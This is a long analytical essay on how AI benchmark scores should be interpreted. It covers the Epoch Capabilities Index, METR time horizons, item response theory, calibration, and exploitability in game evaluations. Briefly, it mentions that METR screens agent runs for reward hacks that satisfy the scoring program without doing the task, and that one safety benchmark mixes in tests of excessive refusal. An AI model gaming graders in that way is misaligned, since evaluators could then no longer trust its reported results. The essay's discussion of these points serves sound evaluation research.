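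Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, which gave Sonnet a score of 1.81 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. GPT-5's score was 46% higher than Sonnet's on the old scale and is 15% higher on the new one. Percentage differences between ECI scores are therefore meaningless, so scores of 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for Astra do not mean that Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable.

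The gap can be interpreted in terms of expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the difficulty and slope of WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The formula gives the following results for these two benchmarks and for two invented ones whose difficulty lies halfway between the models.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 |
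|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 87% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Invented, shallow | 171.5 | 0.08 | 45% | 55% |
| Invented, steep | 171.5 | 0.21 | 37% | 63% |

The same five-point gap can correspond to a negligible difference on one test and a 26-point lead on another. It multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 at the shallower slope and 2.9 at the steeper one.

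A higher ECI also doesn't mean that a model is better at everything. When Astra took the overall lead, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's overall score was later reported as 169. Epoch AI fits all the models jointly, so new results for some models can slightly shift the scores of others.

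The index also has no point at which a model becomes good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Epoch AI now also publishes the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. These probabilities are easier to interpret than a gap in points because they concern only the order of two models and would stay the same if someone stretched the scale. But "more capable" still means higher on this index, and the probabilities assume that the index's formula is right.

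One weak point in the formula is that no finite capability gives an expected score of 100%. Epoch AI therefore lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. At a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. The choice between them is arbitrary but matters, as *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out.

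### Does general capability have a good y-axis?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Critics object that no available scale of general capability has this property, so a graph of AI progress over time has no good y-axis.

Part of the objection follows from the mathematics above. The spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, under which a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. The index also assumes the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, whether the benchmark tests chess puzzles or programming. Without that assumption, the scores only rank the models.

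The critics also argue that a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions would still not measure capability in general, just as running speed does not measure footballing ability. Benchmark authors also design new tests to separate the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the models.

The best reply is that the index can be useful without measuring capability in general. Differences in the index can be read more narrowly, as predicted changes in benchmark scores, and broad comparisons depend little on the exact curve. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the S-curve, and even replacing each model's score with its rank gives numbers that correlate with the ECI at about 0.97. But part of the objection stands, because when two curves fit equally well, we can't use the data to choose between the spacings they give.

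A practical test is to check whether each conclusion still holds when the scores are converted to another unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its capability scores to time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so the gain from GPT-4 to o1-mini is slightly larger than the gain from o1-mini to GPT-5. The corresponding time horizons are about 4, 30 and 181 minutes, which makes the second gain almost six times the first. The conversion preserves the conclusion that GPT-5 is better than o1-mini but reverses the conclusion about which gain is larger.

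The same check clarifies a claim about the pace of progress. The paper estimates that the best models' scores rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.95 times. Gradual acceleration depends on the scale, since the move from θ to T turns a straight line into an accelerating curve. A sudden break is sturdier. If a new scale is a smooth function f of capability C, then its rate of change is

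f′(C) × dC/dt

and f′(C) is the same just before and just after the break, so it cancels out of the ratio. Any smooth change of scale therefore leaves the 1.95 intact.

This answers the objection about spacing, but not the one about changing benchmarks. Many new reasoning tests came into use from 2024 onwards, and if they separate recent models more sharply than the older tests did, the size of a unit on the scale could change around then. The researchers' detection method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. The objection does not undermine the order of the models or their expected benchmark scores, but it is a good reason not to treat the ECI trend alone as a measure of the speed of AI progress.

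### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Scoring rules can also distort differences. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. The chance of passing is the chance per step raised to the tenth power.

| Correct on each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

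A model whose success rate on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% seems to make almost no progress on the whole task. An increase from 90% to 99% per step then raises its pass rate on the whole task from 35% to 90%.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule could produce such jumps. Most of the reported cases used all-or-nothing scoring or multiple choice. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement became gradual.

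Later work supported much but not all of this account. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even under smooth scoring rules, models performed at chance until their training loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) fell below a threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that apparent jumps gradually disappeared as models trained on the kind of task being tested. Scoring rules explain many of the reported jumps, but uneven training on such tasks and real thresholds may explain others.

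An evaluator who sees a jump in an all-or-nothing score should rescore the same answers with partial credit before concluding that an ability appeared suddenly. The all-or-nothing score is still the right one for a user who needs every step to be correct, and the jump is real for that user.

### Does one ability explain the scores?

A single score is easiest to interpret if the test measures one ability. To check this, an evaluator fits a one-ability model and examines the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If one ability is enough to explain the scores, the residuals should look like noise.

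For the ECI, a single ability explains much, but not all, of the data. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explained 81% of the variation on average. But the residuals had a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on software repair and worse on GeoBench, an image-based test, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis by Burnham found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", that distinguishes models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

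Finding one dominant dimension also doesn't show that it is an ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and arithmetic scores rise together because both increase with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size plays the role of age for language models. Social scientists usually use latent factor models, which explain correlations between tests through a few hidden abilities. These don't account for model size, while methods based on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size, don't account for measurement error. Kearns found that both tend to produce "abilities" that mostly track model size.

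In his alternative, size can influence abilities, which in turn influence scores with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, this removed a dominant factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit better than the scaling-law method did. A more flexible model can nearly always describe the data it was fitted to, so success on new benchmarks is better evidence that its abilities capture something general.

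Several abilities can also be mixed within one benchmark. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for this question by question. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which each question has a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the a(θ − b) in the earlier formula becomes

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where d sets the difficulty. If a question has a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 1.5, success on it depends mostly on the second ability, whatever the benchmark's title.

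Ai2 fitted this model to results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without telling the method what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main dimensions emerged, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched their labels, but several safety tests did not:

- BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, aligned much more with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model that loses track of who is who may give the wrong answer without relying on a stereotype.
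- WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, counts failing to provide that knowledge as the desired result. Models with stronger reasoning tended to get lower scores, so a model can look safer simply because it knows less.
- WildJailbreak combines harmful prompts, which aligned more with safety, and harmless ones that test for excessive refusal, which aligned more with reasoning. Their average doesn't show which of the two a model handled badly.

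Ai2 found the same two dimensions every time it repeated the analysis, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the fitting procedure. The choice of benchmarks could still have shaped the result, since six were reasoning tests and ten came from a safety suite. A collection with more coding or vision tests might well produce other dimensions. The findings about individual questions are more useful because they identify specific items that an evaluator can read and perhaps report separately.

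### Does the score agree with the right measures?

Psychologists also test a score by comparing it with other scores. Convergent evidence is agreement with measures of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a weaker relationship with measures of different abilities. A mathematics score should agree with other mathematics scores more closely than with reading scores.

Some convergent evidence supports the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of the models with measured time horizons to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. GPQA-Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

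This is less impressive than it seems, because nearly every measure of AI rose over the same period. Two scores can agree closely just because both separate old models from new ones. A harder test would check whether, among models released within a few months of each other, those with higher ECI scores also tend to have longer time horizons.

Discriminant evidence is hard to find for language models because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, model rankings agreed barely more between tests of the same skill than between benchmarks in general, so a benchmark's label was little help in predicting how models would rank on it. BBQ is another example, because its scores align more closely with reasoning than with other safety tests, although it is meant to measure bias.

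### Do readers draw the right conclusion?

A score can pass all these statistical tests and still mislead people. Intuitions about scale are unreliable, even among people who use the models. In an early version of the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had felt that the earlier step was larger. The index may have been wrong, since the data on GPT-3 were sparse, but a reader who relied on intuition would have misread it whether or not it was.

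The direct test is to show people a score with its usual explanation and ask what they conclude from it. When a score rises from 169 to 174, an evaluator could ask readers whether the new model is 3% more capable, whether it is better at every task, and how much better it should do on a particular benchmark. If many readers answer yes to the first two questions, the presentation needs to change, even if the statistics are sound.

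One remedy is to translate the score into results that readers know. Epoch AI does this with curves that give the expected score on three mathematics benchmarks of increasing difficulty at each ECI. In its 2025 data, GPT-4o mini, with an ECI of 126, scored 91% on school mathematics problems but 7% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

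However, a single expected score can seem more precise than it is. Three models in the same data had an ECI of 138.6, but Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning scored 40% on the mock competition, o3-mini 64% and an early Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%. A reader choosing a model for mathematics would learn more from the spread of scores among models with similar ECIs than from the curve alone.

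## When does a score have operational meaning, and how can this be tested?

Someone choosing a model wants to know what will happen when they use it. A score has operational meaning if they can complete the sentence "a score of x means that if you do [action], you will observe [result]" with an action they could take and a result they could check. "A score of 174 means that the model is highly capable" includes neither an action nor a checkable result.

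A score can meet this standard trivially. A score of 77% on GPQA-Diamond means that if you put the same 198 questions to the model with the same settings, it will get about 77% of them right, but few people have any reason to do that. A score is more useful when it predicts the result of something the reader already planned to do.

A score can equal the observed quantity by construction, bound it, or predict it from past data.

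| Metric | What a user should observe | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Money earned in a simulated business | The balance at the end of that run | Equal |
| Cost per correct solution | Average spending per right answer on the tested tasks | Equal, under assumptions about retries and checking |
| Exploitability | The most a strategy can lose on average, relative to the game's value | Bound |
| Elo gap | The share of games the higher-rated player wins | Prediction |
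| Epoch Capabilities Index | Expected scores on the benchmarks in the index | Prediction |
| Time horizon | Success on about half of similar tasks that take a person that long | Prediction |
| Success forecast for a new task | How often the model solves that task | Prediction |

Equality is the strongest link between a score and an outcome, but it often covers the fewest cases. The money a model earns in a simulated shop is exactly the balance of that run, but it becomes a prediction when someone uses it to guess the result of the next run or of a real shop. A bound holds whatever the opponent does, though it may be far from the usual result. Predictions can be wrong, but they can cover the cases people care about most.

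### Cost per correct solution

If an attempt costs a, checking its answer costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get a right answer. The cost per correct solution is therefore

(a + v) / p

In the earlier example of 50-cent attempts with a 25% chance of success, using $10 of an engineer's time to check each answer would raise the cost from $2 to $42.

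The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. Suppose the model always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the others. Its score is still 25%, so with free checking the formula still gives $2 per correct answer. But a buyer who allows ten tries per task spends 50 cents on each task the model can do and $5 on each one it can't, for a total of $15.50 per correct answer.

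Real agents are somewhere in between. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data, in which AI systems attempt the same software tasks several times. In 83% of system-task pairs, all the runs had the same result. If runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on the system and the task's length, that figure would be about 60%. So when a system's first attempt at a task fails, its next attempt will probably fail too.

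### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to give a capability score an operational meaning. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

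METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

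METR then runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers look for reward hacks, runs in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The number α reflects the model's overall strength, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the 50% horizon is

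t = 2^(α/β)

A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has α/β = 7, so its horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On a 64-minute task, its log-odds are 4.2 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.6, which means a 65% chance of success.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so this model's 80% horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 26 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be 38 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The right success rate depends on the use. An 80% success rate would be useless for running a payroll, but Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that any success rate at all would be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

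A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success on a task picked at random from the suite. Its chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore less useful to someone with a particular task in mind.

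METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because it considers any measurement above 16 hours on its previous suite unreliable.

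### How much do the hours mean?

METR's task lengths depend on the people it timed. METR says these lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because its contractors don't know the project as well as a regular employee would. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

Leaving failed attempts out of the geometric mean creates a bias in the opposite direction, because a task that several engineers failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

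The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human completion time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

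Equal ratios on the time scale may also represent unequal progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f that can bend to fit the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

In results from 26 AI systems, the curve relating task length to difficulty for AI is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. Both are tenfold increases, and they look identical on METR's chart.

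This matters more for the history of AI progress than for current models, because the estimates changed most for GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest systems. But longer tasks could also have flat or steep stretches, so the step from 30 to 300 hours may not resemble earlier ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability (the α in their model) without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own revised horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks more accurately than it tracks hours of human work. This supports reading the chart as a trend but weakens the interpretation in hours, which gives the metric its operational meaning.

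### Testing predictions on held-out tasks

One way to test a predictive score is to compare its forecasts with results that weren't used to produce it. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the model solves about 70% of the tasks for which its predicted chance of success is 70%. Calibration alone isn't enough. If a model solves half of all tasks, a forecast of 50% for every task is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which tasks to give the model.

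Proper scoring rules deal with this. They are penalties that are lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probability. A common one is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while an overconfident 0.9 has a penalty of 0.25. The rule also rewards telling tasks apart. Forecasting 50% for everything costs 0.25 per task, but if half the tasks have a 90% chance and half a 10% chance, a forecaster who knows which are which pays only 0.09.

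Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves this way, dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Splitting a family across groups could have put near-copies of test tasks in the data used for fitting. Their two new models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting, but the improvement was not dramatic. It came mostly from mid-range systems, and for most individual systems the margin of error on the gain included zero.

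One of their scoring rules applies directly to the horizon. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 when the AI fails a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 when it solves a longer one. These are the losses of a user who delegates every task below the horizon, and for whom a failed delegated task is four times as bad as not delegating a task the AI would have solved. A score with a low penalty under this rule is therefore useful to that user, at least on tasks like METR's.

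### Prediction in the setting of use

Held-out tasks still come from the same suite. A harder test is whether the score predicts results where people use the model.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a method meant to carry over to new tasks. A language model rates each question on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and different kinds of knowledge. The researchers then profile the tested model's abilities by looking at how its success varies with the level of each demand. They also train a separate program, an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether the tested model will solve a given question.

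This suits the strict definition well, because a user could rate their own task and get a forecast before running the model. The profile also comes from one model's results, so it doesn't shift when other models are added to the comparison, as an item response theory estimate can. According to the abstract that The Living Library reproduces, the method robustly predicts performance on new task instances. But predicting performance on new benchmark questions only partly shows that the method can predict performance on a week of office work, where requests may be vague and there is no answer key.

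In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the points on the marking scheme. As mentioned earlier, Hong found that even their successors fell short of the standard for an employee.

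An average of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is usable, because a model that meets 13 of 20 requirements every time scores 65% and may never produce work good enough to send out. The results also don't contradict the Epoch index or METR's horizons, because neither predicted a pass rate for these tasks. To test the horizons, Epoch AI could time its staff on each task, read the model's predicted chance of success off METR's curve, and only then run the model.

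*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), suggests that such predictions would often be too optimistic. Naam compared 80% horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With the β of 0.6 from the worked example, a 33-fold error means that tasks with a predicted success rate of 80% would succeed only about 16% of the time.

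The comparison is imperfect because the longer horizons are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and the companies may define tasks and success differently. The comparison is better evidence that horizons transfer poorly to messy work than that METR mismeasured its own tasks. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the assessment covers all of the work rather than only what a program can check.

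METR's November tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A user would not have learned about either weakness from a long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers.

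### Does the score improve a decision?

A score can predict fairly well and still not help anyone. The most practical test is whether people who use it make better decisions than people who don't.

Suppose a firm saves $100 when a delegated task succeeds and loses $150 when it fails. Half of its tasks are short, and the model succeeds on 80% of them. The other half are long, and the model succeeds on 30% of them.

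- Without a score, the firm knows only that the model succeeds 55% of the time. Delegating everything would lose $12.50 per task on average, so it delegates nothing.
- With an accurate score, it delegates only the short tasks and gains 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $150 = $50 on each, or $25 averaged over all its tasks.
- With a score that makes the long tasks look as safe as the short ones, it delegates everything and loses the $12.50 per task.

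An inaccurate score can therefore be worse than none. Even without a published score, a firm can try the model on twenty of its own tasks, so a score is valuable only if it improves on that trial or saves the cost of running one. A full prediction isn't always necessary. For example, a firm that has already decided to buy one of two equally priced models needs to know only which is better for its work.

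Forecasting is another use that people can check. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing 24 hours and deciding by March that this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks. The March measurement had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show whether the forecast needed changing.

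### Is human time a good guide to difficulty for AI?

The time a person needs for a task depends on factors that affect people and models differently. A task may take a person hours because it involves a lot of reading or typing, which a model does quickly. Another may take a person a few seconds because it relies on vision, yet the model may fail it. If such tasks are common, a horizon in human hours is little help in predicting which tasks a model can do.

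The objection is much stronger outside software. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well overall, despite the flat stretch. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time correlated weakly with AI success for video understanding, and that a later study by Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

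Nguyen and Fithian's conversion curve is a partial answer. It corrects the spacing when human time predicts difficulty but the relationship isn't linear. However, a curve based on length alone can't distinguish between tasks of the same length that differ widely in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing the curve with the difficulty of every task plotted around it, so that readers can see where human time stops predicting difficulty.

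Zhou and colleagues go further by using several features of a task. Two one-hour tasks may require very different amounts of knowledge and reasoning, and their 18 scales can capture the difference. A profile of abilities is harder to quote than a number of hours, but a predicted chance of success on a named task is just as easy to understand and may be the better number to report to users.

A third approach estimates human time from the models' own results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks together. On METR's tasks, where the human times were known, they fitted a straight line,

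log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

which explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a 30-minute task would get an estimate of 30 × 2.26², or about 2.6 hours. They then applied the line to four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and a set of cybersecurity challenges, and report that the estimates agree well with the human times available there.

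This saves the cost of timing people, but the objection still applies because the method assumes that tasks that are harder for AI take people longer. If models struggle with a puzzle that people solve in seconds, BRIDGE will label it as a long task. It also can't separate a 2-minute task from a 30-minute one if both are equally hard for models, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch suggests that many such pairs exist. Liu and colleagues' finding that horizons double about every six months is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although they present it as independent, because they used METR's human times to set their scale.

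### Is generality the right target?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed benchmark can't represent everything people do with a general-purpose model, and that evaluations should measure abilities that predict performance on untested tasks. If they are right, the most operationally meaningful property may be generality, meaning how consistently a model succeeds across all kinds of tasks up to a given difficulty.

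If a model were highly general, its score could support a very useful prediction, that the model will almost certainly succeed on any task below a given difficulty. But an average success rate doesn't show whether a model is general. Suppose one model succeeds on 95% of tasks below that difficulty in each of ten fields, while another succeeds on all of them in eight fields and on 75% in the other two. Both average 95%, but the second model's average would mislead someone who works in one of its two weak fields.

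The evidence on current models doesn't support that sentence. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and even among software tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others. A generality score would also depend on how the evaluator divides work into fields and weights them, just as an average depends on its mix of questions.

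Evaluators can test generality by leaving out a whole field, predicting a model's success there from its results elsewhere, and scoring the forecasts as before. From the size of the error, users could judge how far to trust a general score in an untested field. Users who already know which task they need done would still do better with a forecast for that task.

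## What does distance from equilibrium play tell us?

Forecasting success requires an agreed standard of success, which strategic tasks often lack because the best move depends on the opponent. Game theory offers a standard that doesn't depend on any particular opponent. An evaluator computes a game's equilibrium and scores a model by how far its play is from that equilibrium. Evaluators can measure this distance in several ways, which can rank the same players in opposite orders.

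### Three measures on one small game

The simplest measure is the share of moves that match the equilibrium:

match rate = matching moves / all moves

Counting how often a player's moves match the equilibrium works badly when the equilibrium is mixed. In the small game from the first section, Row's equilibrium strategy plays A 40% of the time and B 60%. If any move that the equilibrium sometimes makes counts as a match, every player scores 100%. If only the more likely move counts, a player who always chooses B scores 100%, while Steady, who plays the equilibrium exactly, scores 60%.

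A better comparison uses the whole mix of moves. Total variation distance is

½ Σ |σ(a) − σ*(a)|

where σ(a) is the player's probability of choosing move a and σ*(a) is the equilibrium's. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, use this formula to score language models decision by decision in small games with hidden information. It equals the share of probability that would have to move for the two mixes to agree. Leaning plays A with probability 0.6, so its distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

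Exploitability ignores the equilibrium mix and looks at payoffs. It is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best reply. For a Row player who chooses A with probability p, this is

0.2 − min(3p − 1, 1 − 2p)

The best reply to Leaning is B. Leaning earns −0.2 a round against B, so its exploitability is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Steady earns 0.2 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

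| Row player | Chance of A | Moves matching B | Distance | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning | 0.6 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mostly B | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always B | 0 | 100% | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Always B ranks first by match rate, although it is the easiest player to beat. Leaning and Mostly B are equally far from the equilibrium mix, but a well-informed opponent can win 50% more from Mostly B than from Leaning. Winnings against an equilibrium opponent would not reveal these differences, so we can't tell how exploitable frontier models are from the fact that they break even on *GENSTRAT*'s solved games.

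Regret is closely related to exploitability, but it is measured against the opponents a player actually met. Against a Column player who always chooses A, Steady averages 0.2 a round. It could have earned 2 by always choosing A, so its regret is 1.8. Leaning averages 0.8, so its regret is only 1.2. An unexploitable player can have high regret because it never takes advantage of a weak opponent.

### What happens when the payoffs change slightly

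Suppose option A pays 1 + ε dollars, option B pays 1 dollar, and a player always picks B. If ε rises from −0.001 to 0.001, A becomes the better option and the player's match rate drops from 100% to 0%, even though the player hasn't changed. Regret is zero when ε is negative and equals ε when it is positive, so it rises by only a tenth of a cent.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that exploitability always has this kind of stability in two-player zero-sum games. They score a pair of mixes, p for Row and q for Column, by

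E = maxᵢ (Mq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀM)ⱼ

where M is the table of Row's payoffs. The first term is the most that Row could average against Column's mix, and the second is the least to which Column could hold Row's mix. If both are equilibrium strategies, the two terms equal the value of the game and E is zero.

Each entry in Mq and pᵀM is an average of payoffs, weighted by probabilities that add up to 1. If no payoff changes by more than δ, no entry can change by more than δ, and neither can the largest or smallest entry. The difference between the two terms therefore changes by at most 2δ, however many moves the game has.

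When a solver returns only one equilibrium, a tiny change in payoffs can cause a large change in a player's distance from it. In matching pennies, Row wins ε when both players choose the same side of a coin and loses ε when they differ. For any positive ε, the only equilibrium is for both to play 50/50. At ε = 0, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver that breaks ties with a pure strategy may return "always heads". An always-heads player's distance from the solver's answer then drops from 0.5 to 0, while its exploitability only falls from ε to 0.

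The guarantee applies only to fixed strategies. A model may still change its play erratically when the payoffs change, which will change its exploitability. Evaluators divide exploitability by the range of payoffs to compare games with different stakes, but this also weakens the guarantee. In matching pennies with payoffs of ε and −ε, the range is 2ε, so a pair of always-heads players gets the same normalised score for every positive ε, however small.

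### Recall or computation?

Nie and colleagues used exploitability to test whether a model can work out equilibria or only reproduces memorised ones. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered correctly on textbook games with recognisable names. They then gave it new payoff tables with no names or stories and asked for both players' probabilities. An attempt succeeded if E, divided by twice the payoff range, was below 0.10. This threshold isn't very strict, since Leaning paired with an equilibrium Column player would pass at 0.4/6, or about 0.07.

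The researchers gave the model four attempts at each of 50 games per size and counted the best one. It succeeded on 34% of 2×2 games, 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games. A simple rule, which picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad, succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28%. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate, to 10% on 2×2 games.

The researchers then trained the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 games, in two ways. Training on a solver's answers raised its success on 5×5 games to 61%, or 33% when only the first attempt counted. Training with exploitability as the reward, without any answers to copy, averaged 37% over three runs, which scored 58%, 40% and 14%. Each game was new, so the improvement can't come from memorizing particular games.

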